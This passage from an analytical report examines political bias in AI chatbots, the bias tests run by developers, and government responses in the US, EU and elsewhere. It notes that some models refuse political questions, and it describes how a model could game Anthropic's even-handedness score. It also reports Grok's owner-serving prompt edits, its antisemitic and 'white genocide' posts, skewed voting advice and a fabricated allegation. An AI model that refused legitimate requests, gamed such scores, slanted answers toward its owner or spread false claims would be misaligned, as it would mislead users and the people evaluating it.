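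### Five meanings of neutrality

People who ask for a neutral chatbot may want quite different things. Voter ID laws, for example, raise both contested and factual questions. People disagree about whether states should require photo ID at polling places, although surveys find that large majorities of Americans support the requirement. The frequency of in-person voter impersonation is a factual question, and documented cases are very rare.

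| Standard | Should states require photo ID? | Is impersonation at the polls common? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal treatment of paired requests | Write equally good essays for and against | Write equally good essays saying it is common and saying it is rare |
| Balance of views | Give the main arguments on each side | Give both claims similar room |
| The median voter's position | Yes | Whatever the median voter believes |
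| Refusal to take sides | Decline to answer | Decline to answer, if the topic counts as political |
| Accuracy alone | Report the evidence on fraud and turnout, with no verdict | No |

Equal treatment applies to pairs of requests, so it doesn't determine how a chatbot should answer a single question. A chatbot can also meet this standard by flattering both sides. ChatGPT treated Forum AI's opposing voter-ID prompts equally when it agreed with both, but most people wouldn't call that neutral.

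Presenting opposing views evenly works well on contested questions, but on factual ones it makes false claims look respectable. OpenAI's rule of weighing views by both how widely people accept them and how well the evidence supports them only partly avoids this problem, because the two criteria conflict whenever many people believe something false.

Defining neutrality as the median voter's position gives a definite answer, but that answer depends on the electorate. A chatbot would have to favour one health system in Sweden and another in Texas, and change its answers when public opinion shifted. Hall has suggested a milder version, in which companies measure how slanted users think the answers are and adjust them accordingly. This could win trust from both parties, but it could also lead chatbots to soften facts that one party dislikes.

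Refusal is easy to apply evenly, but it gives people no answer. Accuracy alone is the right standard for the question about impersonation, but it can't settle whether a small reduction in fraud would justify a small reduction in turnout. A chatbot can also mislead by choosing which accurate facts to mention.

A sensible developer would combine these standards, so that the chatbot follows the evidence on facts, presents the main views on values, and gives equal help to people arguing for either side. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic come close to this. But many real questions mix facts and values, and a test has to turn the answers into a score, so each company had to decide which failures to count.

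### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI published its test of political bias in October 2025, for which it wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from US party platforms and cultural disputes. The five versions range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. In the charged liberal question on immigration, the speaker complains of "racist border militarization", while in the charged conservative one, the speaker says the country "is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

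One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased). It looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view on political grounds, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- echoing the user's political stance and amplifying it
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side of an issue that has several legitimate sides, when the user didn't ask for that
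- refusing a political question without a good reason.

This list covers some problems that comparing paired requests would miss. For example, a chatbot that agrees with everybody would score lower for amplifying each user's stance.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, both older models, and scores about 30% lower for its two GPT-5 models. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard didn't score zero. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. When they failed, they mostly presented opinions as their own, covered only one side or amplified the user's language, and they rarely refused to answer.

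Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could be a left-wing slant that appears mainly when a user invites it. It could also come from the wording of the questions, which aren't exact counterparts. For example, the liberal border question mentions children dying and the conservative one doesn't. OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by asking people from both parties to rate how provocative each question is, then comparing the models' answers to questions with equal ratings.

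OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show political bias, based on running the same grader on a sample of real traffic. Most of those responses had nothing to do with politics, so the figure understates how often political responses are biased. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US Claude conversations involve politics. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses did, OpenAI's estimate would mean bias in fewer than about one political response in 575.

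That rate is still tiny compared with the LessWrong essay's result, where the newer GPT-5.5 tilted left in most of its answers under strict scoring. The essay used contested policy questions, whereas many political conversations are about routine matters such as how to register to vote. The two graders must also have had very different thresholds. A slight tilt in an answer that covers both sides would count in the essay's scoring but might not in OpenAI's.

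OpenAI says its detailed evaluation covered only US English, but that early results elsewhere show the same kinds of bias. The evaluation also excluded answers that use web search, because separate systems retrieve and choose the sources. The 30% improvement therefore does not cover which newspapers ChatGPT cites.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tries to reduce political slant through training as well as the system prompt. In what it calls character training, it rewards a model for answers that come closer to a set of written traits. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists several political traits that Anthropic has used since early 2024, including answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. In an April 2026 post that traeai republished, the company says that equal treatment of political views is also a principle in Claude's constitution,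 the document that sets out the model's values.

Some of the traits conflict. One has Claude avoid rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as political advertising, but Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints on request, and its test includes requests for persuasive essays. A model that took the trait literally would refuse some of those requests. Anthropic calls the process experimental and says it regularly revises the traits.

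In its November 2025 test, Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on six models. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in a pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with a system prompt |
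| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Yes |

As the last column shows, Anthropic gave its own models a prompt with newly added instructions on political even-handedness, while GPT-5 had no prompt. This difference may explain some of the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but Gemini also had no prompt and still came first.

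The models ranked differently on the other two measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers, compared with 35% for Sonnet 4.5 and 34% for Grok 4. (Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it eleven days later.) Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, Opus 4.1 refused 5%, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, and Grok 4 refused almost none.

Anthropic has repeated the test on later models. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was about as even-handed as two earlier models and acknowledged opposing views nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, shows a clearer gain. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and its refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests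 for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of something. With the system prompt, Fable 5.1 did about as well as other recent Claude models.

Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, the company announced an even-handedness score of 99% for all three of its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That score doesn't cover a newer model, whose release Anthropic later announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

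The scores behind the rise from 94% to 99% aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed its grading set-up along the way, which shifted the earlier scores slightly. The comparison between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is more reliable, since both scores come from the same report. A score of 99% also leaves only about 13 of the 1,350 pairs counted as uneven, which is too few to distinguish one good model from another.

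The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran a small check with 36 mirrored pairs. A judge model from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. Repeated runs gave stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. This roughly supports Anthropic, but even a perfect score on 36 pairs is compatible with a true even-handedness rate of about 90%.

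A deeper problem is that Anthropic's grader looks for similar strength of evidence on both sides, even when the evidence clearly favours one. Suppose one user asks for research showing that impersonation at the polls is common and another asks for research showing that it is rare. An honest model would give the second user much more evidence and lose marks for it. A model could avoid the penalty by padding the weaker case or leaving evidence out of the stronger one. Anthropic separately tells Claude to be accurate, but the even-handedness score doesn't reward accuracy. The test would be fairer if it left out pairs in which the evidence clearly favours one side, or graded those pairs for accuracy.

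### Google and Meta

Google learned early that correcting one bias can create another. In 2024 its Gemini chatbot produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's founders and nineteenth-century senators, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias in training. Conservatives took the images as proof of a "woke" agenda. Google later said it designs Gemini to be neutral, but this describes its aim and doesn't measure whether the chatbot is neutral.

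Most of the evidence that Gemini presents both sides comes from outside Google. Gemini had the top score in a test by Anthropic, a competitor with little reason to favor it. A later version was the most balanced chatbot in the Washington Post's test, but not in Vetto's long conversations.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and said it wanted to remove the bias. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for the previous model. It also said that Llama 4 showed a strong political lean about half as often as its predecessor, and about as often as Grok.

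Seven months later, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4 Maverick, the highest of the six models it tested. The model also had by far the lowest score for even-handedness. The companies asked different questions, so both refusal rates may be right. In the Oversight Board's study, too, the same model's refusals depended heavily on the kind of request.

The choice of grader also affected Llama's score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded 250 of the prompts as a check, it and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers even though one of them, while neutral and helpful in tone, didn't do what the user had asked. Claude graded such pairs more strictly, which makes more sense when the user has asked for an essay.

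### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk promotes xAI's Grok as "maximally truth-seeking" and as an alternative to "woke AI". In February 2025, users on his social network X noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025).

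This instruction created a source preference that had nothing to do with reliability. It would have excluded an accurate newspaper that criticised Musk and kept an inaccurate one that praised him. Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the value of letting users read the prompt. Users did catch the line quickly, which supports his argument, but there would have been no line to find if xAI had trained the same preference into the model. The episode also showed that one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner and the president.

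After Grok made unprompted claims of "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change and said it would publish the system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. Any controls xAI had added since February had not prevented the incident.

The changes in July were different because xAI didn't attribute them to a rogue employee. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes new instructions for Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Grok also draws on posts on X, and singling out the media makes those posts look more trustworthy by comparison, even though a little scepticism about opinion in the press is reasonable.

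That month a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population steady. The question has no factual answer, so Musk had replaced an opinion he disliked with another opinion. A neutral chatbot would have described several views.

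Brookings cites a *New York Times* comparison in which Grok's July version gave answers further to the right than the May version on more than half of a set of political questions, with the largest shift on government and the economy. Brookings thinks further training was the most likely cause. The new instructions may also have contributed, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

On 8 July Grok also posted antisemitic messages on X, some praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts and later apologised, blaming a code change that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

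Grok's later results depend on how neutrality is measured. Grok helped both sides about equally on Anthropic's paired prompts, but it often gave only one side in the Post's test and leaned right in Forum AI's. A chatbot can evidently pass a test of equal treatment even if its owner edits individual answers to suit their own preferences.

### Developers as their own graders

Brookings says outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and Anthropic developed their tests, whether a company could game them, whether the two measure the same thing, or whether anyone has audited them. The complaint about secrecy applies to OpenAI but less to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions for anyone to use. Anthropic also ranked its own models below Google's and xAI's, which would be unlikely if it had rigged the test.

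Self-interest is more likely to affect what a company chooses to measure. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing requests equally and then tests whether it does. In those tests, Claude Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as Anthropic's other models of the time, yet every one-sided answer it gave in the Post's test leaned left. These results can both be true, but a company that publishes only the first kind of test will look better than one that publishes both.

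Using a model as the grader raises a further problem, because models that learned from similar text may overlook the same slant, much as they seem to share mistakes about news outlets. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The models' judgements are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong. Human graders from both parties would be a better check, even if they agreed less.

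The companies also publish these scores under political pressure. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic promoted its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI", and Tech Policy Press describes AI companies as defending themselves against attacks from the right before the 2026 midterms. Such pressure could lead a company to tilt its models towards the government's views while calling them neutral. Brookings looked for such a shift in late 2025 and found no meaningful move to the right in any mainstream chatbot except Grok.

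An outside body could fix most of these weaknesses by keeping its prompts secret until after each test, so that no developer could train on them, and by using politically mixed human graders and long conversations. Long conversations matter because chatbots seem to drift most when a user keeps pushing, and Anthropic's test grades only one answer to one short prompt.

### NewsGuard's scores beside chatbot answers

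Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's bias score covers the choice of news sources. OpenAI excluded web search, and none of Anthropic's three measures concerns which outlets a model cites. In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard's own browser extension, which people pay for and install themselves, adds the ratings, and the announcement describes no action by OpenAI or Google.

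The extension adds its scores to the sources a chatbot has already cited. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT answered a question about Ukrainian border crossings and cited TASS, Russia's state news agency. The extension showed TASS's score of 15 out of 100 beside the link and let the user see the reasons for it.

The extension therefore warns subscribers but doesn't improve ChatGPT's answers, because it doesn't change which pages ChatGPT retrieves or how it uses them. People without the extension see no scores. Each score rates a whole outlet, so readers can't use it to judge whether TASS is right about a particular crossing. The extension covers about 13,000 sites, but may not include a fake local newspaper that appeared last month.

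Without it, people may have little warning. In 7.7% of the answers in NewsGuard's September audit, the only source named in the text was a partisan site.

OpenAI or Google could do more by using NewsGuard's ratings during retrieval, before the model writes its answer. But that would impose NewsGuard's judgements on all users, including the many conservatives who think those judgements unfair. People who distrust NewsGuard can choose not to install an extension.

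## Purchasing rules, state inquiries and regulators abroad

Most official action on chatbot slant relies on powers that governments already had. The US government chooses which products it buys, state attorneys general enforce consumer law, and German courts apply ordinary rules about false statements. The European Union and China have also passed rules with AI in mind, but only China's rules dictate which political content a chatbot may produce.

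### What the US government will buy

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

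Trump told his budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A company could therefore argue that a model with an openly declared political leaning complies, which makes the principle closer to a disclosure rule than its name suggests. The principle also bans only judgments that developers build in intentionally, so a slant that came accidentally from the training text would not break it.

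The order cites three anecdotes. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in images, another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third produced answers opposing "misgendering" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three involve race or sex and offended conservatives, but the order's principle applies to both political sides. An agency applying it fairly would also have had to question Grok's short-lived instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, although xAI could have replied that the instruction was visible to users.

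The order binds government agencies rather than companies, and Trump writes in it that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" sold privately. It could still affect the public, because developers generally sell agencies the same underlying models as everyone else. But a developer could write a separate system prompt for its government customers and leave the public's chatbot unchanged.

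### What vendors have to show

Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, gave agencies their instructions on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He restated the neutrality principle but dropped the words "such as DEI".

Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

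- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- guides or other resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. None of it measures slant, unless the card happens to include a test of political bias.

An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's bias tests. Vought's example is paired prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic uses. The agency can also ask about system prompts, content filters, training that took place abroad, and changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. But Vought sets no common test or pass mark, so an agency might learn that a model scored 94% for even-handedness on its developer's own test and have no way to tell whether that is good enough.

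In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are fair. Agencies can leave the new terms out of an existing contract if adding them is impracticable, but must add them before extending it. In Vought's defence, Trump had told him to avoid being too prescriptive and to let vendors comply in different ways.

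The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it there. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### The contract terms

The order's main penalty applies when a vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time. The agency can then end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, spent much of 2026 trying to write a clause to put the principles into practice.

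The US General Services Administration (GSA) published a first draft of its proposed AI clause on 6 March and a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Microsoft, Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir were among the critics of the June draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). One of the main complaints was about the "unbiased AI principles".

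The final version is much milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's bill for removing the model can't exceed 25% of the value of the affected order.

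The government gained some discretion, however. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor must also report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the model's outputs. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

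Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and fears that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose content they dislike. Her worry is reasonable because officials have the right to suspend a model at any time, so they could use a vague standard to put pressure on a vendor quickly.

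The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. The next day, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told its buyers in a memo that compliance with the president's order and Vought's guidance was mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's templates, which buyers can adapt to the risk of each purchase.

No agency is publicly known to have cancelled a contract because a vendor broke either principle. The government broke with Anthropic early in 2026 over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not over the order. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that GSA's first draft followed soon after.

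### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Missouri tried to use its ordinary consumer law against chatbot makers in July 2025, before a December executive order sought to curb state AI laws. Andrew Bailey, then the state's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which the Media Research Center had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism.

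In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) writes that three of the six chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, ranked Trump last and that one refused to answer. He considers that ranking plainly wrong because Trump moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords and has Jewish family members. He argues that such answers may be false advertising under the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act if the companies present their chatbots as sources of undistorted fact. He also suggests that the companies could lose the federal immunity that protects websites from liability for what others post.

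Bailey asked each company whether it had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also requested all documents on how the company suppresses or demotes "any particular input", and all those explaining Trump's ranking. The Missouri Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, calls this a formal demand, but in the letter Bailey asks for "voluntary compliance".

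The case was weak even before any constitutional objection. The embassy move is a fact, but how much it should count in a ranking on antisemitism is a matter of opinion. Bailey cites only one question and doesn't mention repeating the test. His letter to Microsoft also quotes no advertisement or statement in which the company promised neutral answers, which a false-advertising case would need. The results in the letter and the press release also differ, since the press release names only ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini as ranking Trump last and leaves out Copilot.

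OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment or didn't respond, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that an attorney general can't use the threat of a consumer investigation to change how a product ranks the president. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous".

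Douek also pointed out that such letters can work without a court victory, because internal documents may embarrass a company or the company may prefer to appease officials. Some of Bailey's questions were still good. The public would benefit from knowing whether a company has reason to believe that its model treats people differently by party. A letter based on a proper test of many prompts would have been much harder to dismiss.

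In Congress, the complaint has been about government pressure on chatbot companies, which Bailey was applying. In March 2025 Representative Jim Jordan, a Republican, subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor lawful speech in their AI products.

### The FTC and NewsGuard

The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard began over advertising. It matters for chatbots because reliability ratings like NewsGuard's are one of the few ready-made tools for keeping propaganda and fake local newspapers out of their answers.

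In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman two months later, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. He later said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets a "free pass". In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records, including its methods, its journalistic materials and the names of its employees and the outlets it had rated since 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the company handed over more than 41,000 pages, then asked the agency to cancel the demand, and sued in February 2026.

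NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for journalism that the First Amendment protects. It says its criteria are apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticised or sued it over low ratings. According to *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* (Foretek, 2026), the FTC replied that it was investigating collusion in digital advertising, that NewsGuard couldn't show retaliation and that the company had mischaracterised Ferguson's remarks.

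The FTC is right that competing advertising agencies could break antitrust law by agreeing to withhold money from certain websites, whatever the websites' politics. But the FTC's remedies go further than banning such agreements. In April 2026 it settled with the advertising groups Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which may no longer direct clients' money according to views about the "veracity of news reporting" or an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", unless the advertiser explicitly asks. Even when acting alone, these groups therefore can't avoid unreliable outlets by default. The FTC had already imposed much the same condition on Omnicom.

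The FTC then withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement had resolved the matter. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made things worse, because it discouraged more potential customers from using its ratings.

Judge Dabney Friedrich soon afterwards denied NewsGuard a preliminary injunction against the FTC because it hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm without one. She didn't decide whether the agency had retaliated, and NewsGuard can ask for one again. NewsGuard appealed at once and argued in June that the investigation's financial burden restricts its speech, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). When the appeals court heard the case in October, the judges asked NewsGuard's lawyer what kind of harm the company had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm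 From FTC Orders*.

Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors conservative media, has had more success than NewsGuard with a similar challenge. It won an injunction against an FTC investigation in August 2025, and an appeals court left the injunction in place that October, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2025). So NewsGuard's setback doesn't mean that courts will generally let the agency investigate its critics.

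The settlements don't bind OpenAI or Google, which remain free to filter search results by reliability ratings. But a cautious lawyer might advise them against it, given how the FTC has treated advertising firms that used such ratings.

### Chatbots as voting advisers in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority, which also coordinates the country's oversight of algorithms, published a test of chatbots a week before the general election of 29 October 2025. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat the views of invented voters who matched particular parties, and asked which party suited each voter. It then compared the advice with that of established Dutch voting aids.

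The chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Some parties, including the centre-right CDA, hardly ever came first, even when the voter's views matched theirs.

This is a serious failure that most tests of slant would miss. The chatbots drew left-leaning voters towards one large party and right-leaning voters towards another, at the expense of smaller parties and those in between, so an average on a left–right scale could look balanced. Miyazaki and Hall found what looks like a related problem in Japan, where all the chatbots they tested sent left-leaning voters to the Communist Party.

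The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent this use. Refusing to give voting advice is easier to defend than refusing most other political requests, because Dutch voters already have voting-advice tools whose questions and methods they can inspect. A chatbot could still explain what each party proposes.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if its maker intends it to be used to influence an election or how people vote. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep records and provide human oversight. The EU planned to apply these duties from August 2026 but later moved to postpone them.

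The word "intends" limits the rule. A company that launched a voting-advice chatbot would have trouble arguing that the rule didn't apply. OpenAI can argue that it sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, even though some people ask it whom to vote for, which is the kind of use the Dutch test examined.

A separate part of the Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models. Their developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include harmful manipulation under the EU's code of practice for these companies. This means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example when someone uses a model to deceive an electorate. A chatbot that gives one side of a debate four sentences and the other side one probably falls well short of that.

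The Digital Services Act is better suited to everyday slant. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess foreseeable harm to "civic discourse and electoral processes", take reasonable steps against it and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

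Lawmakers wrote the Act for services that host or find other people's content, so its application to chatbots depends on the product. AI summaries in Google Search and Grok on X are part of services the Act clearly covers. Its application to ChatGPT on its own is less clear, but ChatGPT's search feature resembles a search engine, and in 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it.

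The Commission has used these powers on AI products, though not over political slant. In May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, it ordered Microsoft to hand over documents about AI features in its search engine Bing, citing the risk that false answers or deepfakes could mislead voters. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation of X over Grok, after the chatbot produced sexualised images of real people.

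A clear advantage of a risk assessment over Missouri's approach is that the company has to look for problems before anyone complains. The weakness is that the company does the initial assessment itself, so Google could honestly report that it had assessed Gemini for political balance even if its test could never detect what the Dutch found.

### German courts and false statements

German law gives people and organisations a remedy when a chatbot makes false claims about them. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over Grok's claim to X users that Campact, a progressive campaign group, was funded by taxpayers. The court treated the claim as xAI's own statement, even though a model had generated it.

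The same month, a court in Frankfurt rejected such a claim by a medical association, which had sued Google under competition law over an AI summary about an operation. The court ruled against the association because the summary was not false when read as a whole, but accepted that a false summary could in principle be unlawful.

Courts can decide such cases without defining political balance, because whether Campact receives public money can be checked. Campact also has an obvious interest in correcting the record. But this kind of liability does little to address slant. If Grok had mentioned only true but unflattering facts about Campact, Campact would have had a much weaker case, and individual readers would struggle to prove that a one-sided answer had harmed them.

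### China's control of political content

Under Chinese interim measures that took effect in August 2023, public generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

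A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for this. A developer should exclude a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, which includes forbidden political content. The developer must also keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse, and another 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, culture and history. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second.

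The second list stops a developer from satisfying the censors by making its chatbot silent on politics. The chatbot has to discuss the political system and say acceptable things about it. This requirement may help explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the Chinese authorities so favourably in the Oversight Board's test.

The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, but if a developer filters its training data to satisfy them, the effects may persist in a model that people download elsewhere. Vought's guidance lets American agencies request details of any changes a developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules.

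### Which tool reaches which problem

These approaches differ most in what triggers them.

| Tool | Trigger | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying power (US order) | A model that an agency buys fails to meet the contract's terms | Products that only the public uses |
| Investigation (Missouri, FTC) | An official suspects wrongdoing | Can impose costs on a target that has done nothing wrong |
| Risk assessment (EU) | A large service could foreseeably harm elections or public debate | The company chooses how to measure the risk |
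| Liability (Germany) | A chatbot makes a false statement about someone | Answers that are true but one-sided |
| Direct control (China) | Content breaks the state's rules | Slant in the state's favour |

Suppose a chatbot keeps recommending one large party to voters whose views match a smaller one, as in the Netherlands. The American order would apply only if an agency had bought the model, and might not apply even then, because the fault may be unintentional. The smaller party would have little basis for a defamation suit, since the chatbot has made no damaging false claim about it. Consumer-protection investigators would need to find a promise that the company had broken. EU risk assessment fits the case best, provided that the service is large enough to be covered and the assessment includes a test like the Dutch one.

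If a chatbot fabricates a criminal allegation against a candidate, as a Google model did against Senator Marsha Blackburn, liability is a better tool than regulation. The candidate can sue without waiting for a regulator, and the judge has to decide only whether the claim is true and who is responsible for it.

Who uses a regulatory tool matters as much as how it is designed. Bailey was defending a president from his own party, and Ferguson had publicly condemned NewsGuard before his agency demanded its records. The Dutch authority, by contrast, is independent of ministers, and it found fault with the recommendations it tested for parties at both ends of the political spectrum. Publishing the results before the election gave voters a reason to look elsewhere for advice, with very little risk to free speech, and the authority didn't have to order anyone to change an answer.

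## The US Federal Trade Commission's case that hidden slant is deception

Federal purchasing rules don't cover chatbots that only the public uses. The FTC tried to cover such chatbots on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC argues that a company that secretly steers a chatbot towards ideological ends deceives its customers and so violates Section 5 of the FTC Act. The argument is fairly strong where a company has broken a specific promise about how it builds its chatbot. It is much weaker against the slant that researchers have measured, because much of that slant may be unintended or concern matters of opinion.

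### An order about state laws

The proposal began as part of a campaign against state regulation of AI. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the FTC to explain how Section 5 bears on state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The order also asked White House advisers to draft a law that would override state AI rules. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF read that request as a sign that the order's drafters knew a policy statement alone couldn't override state law.

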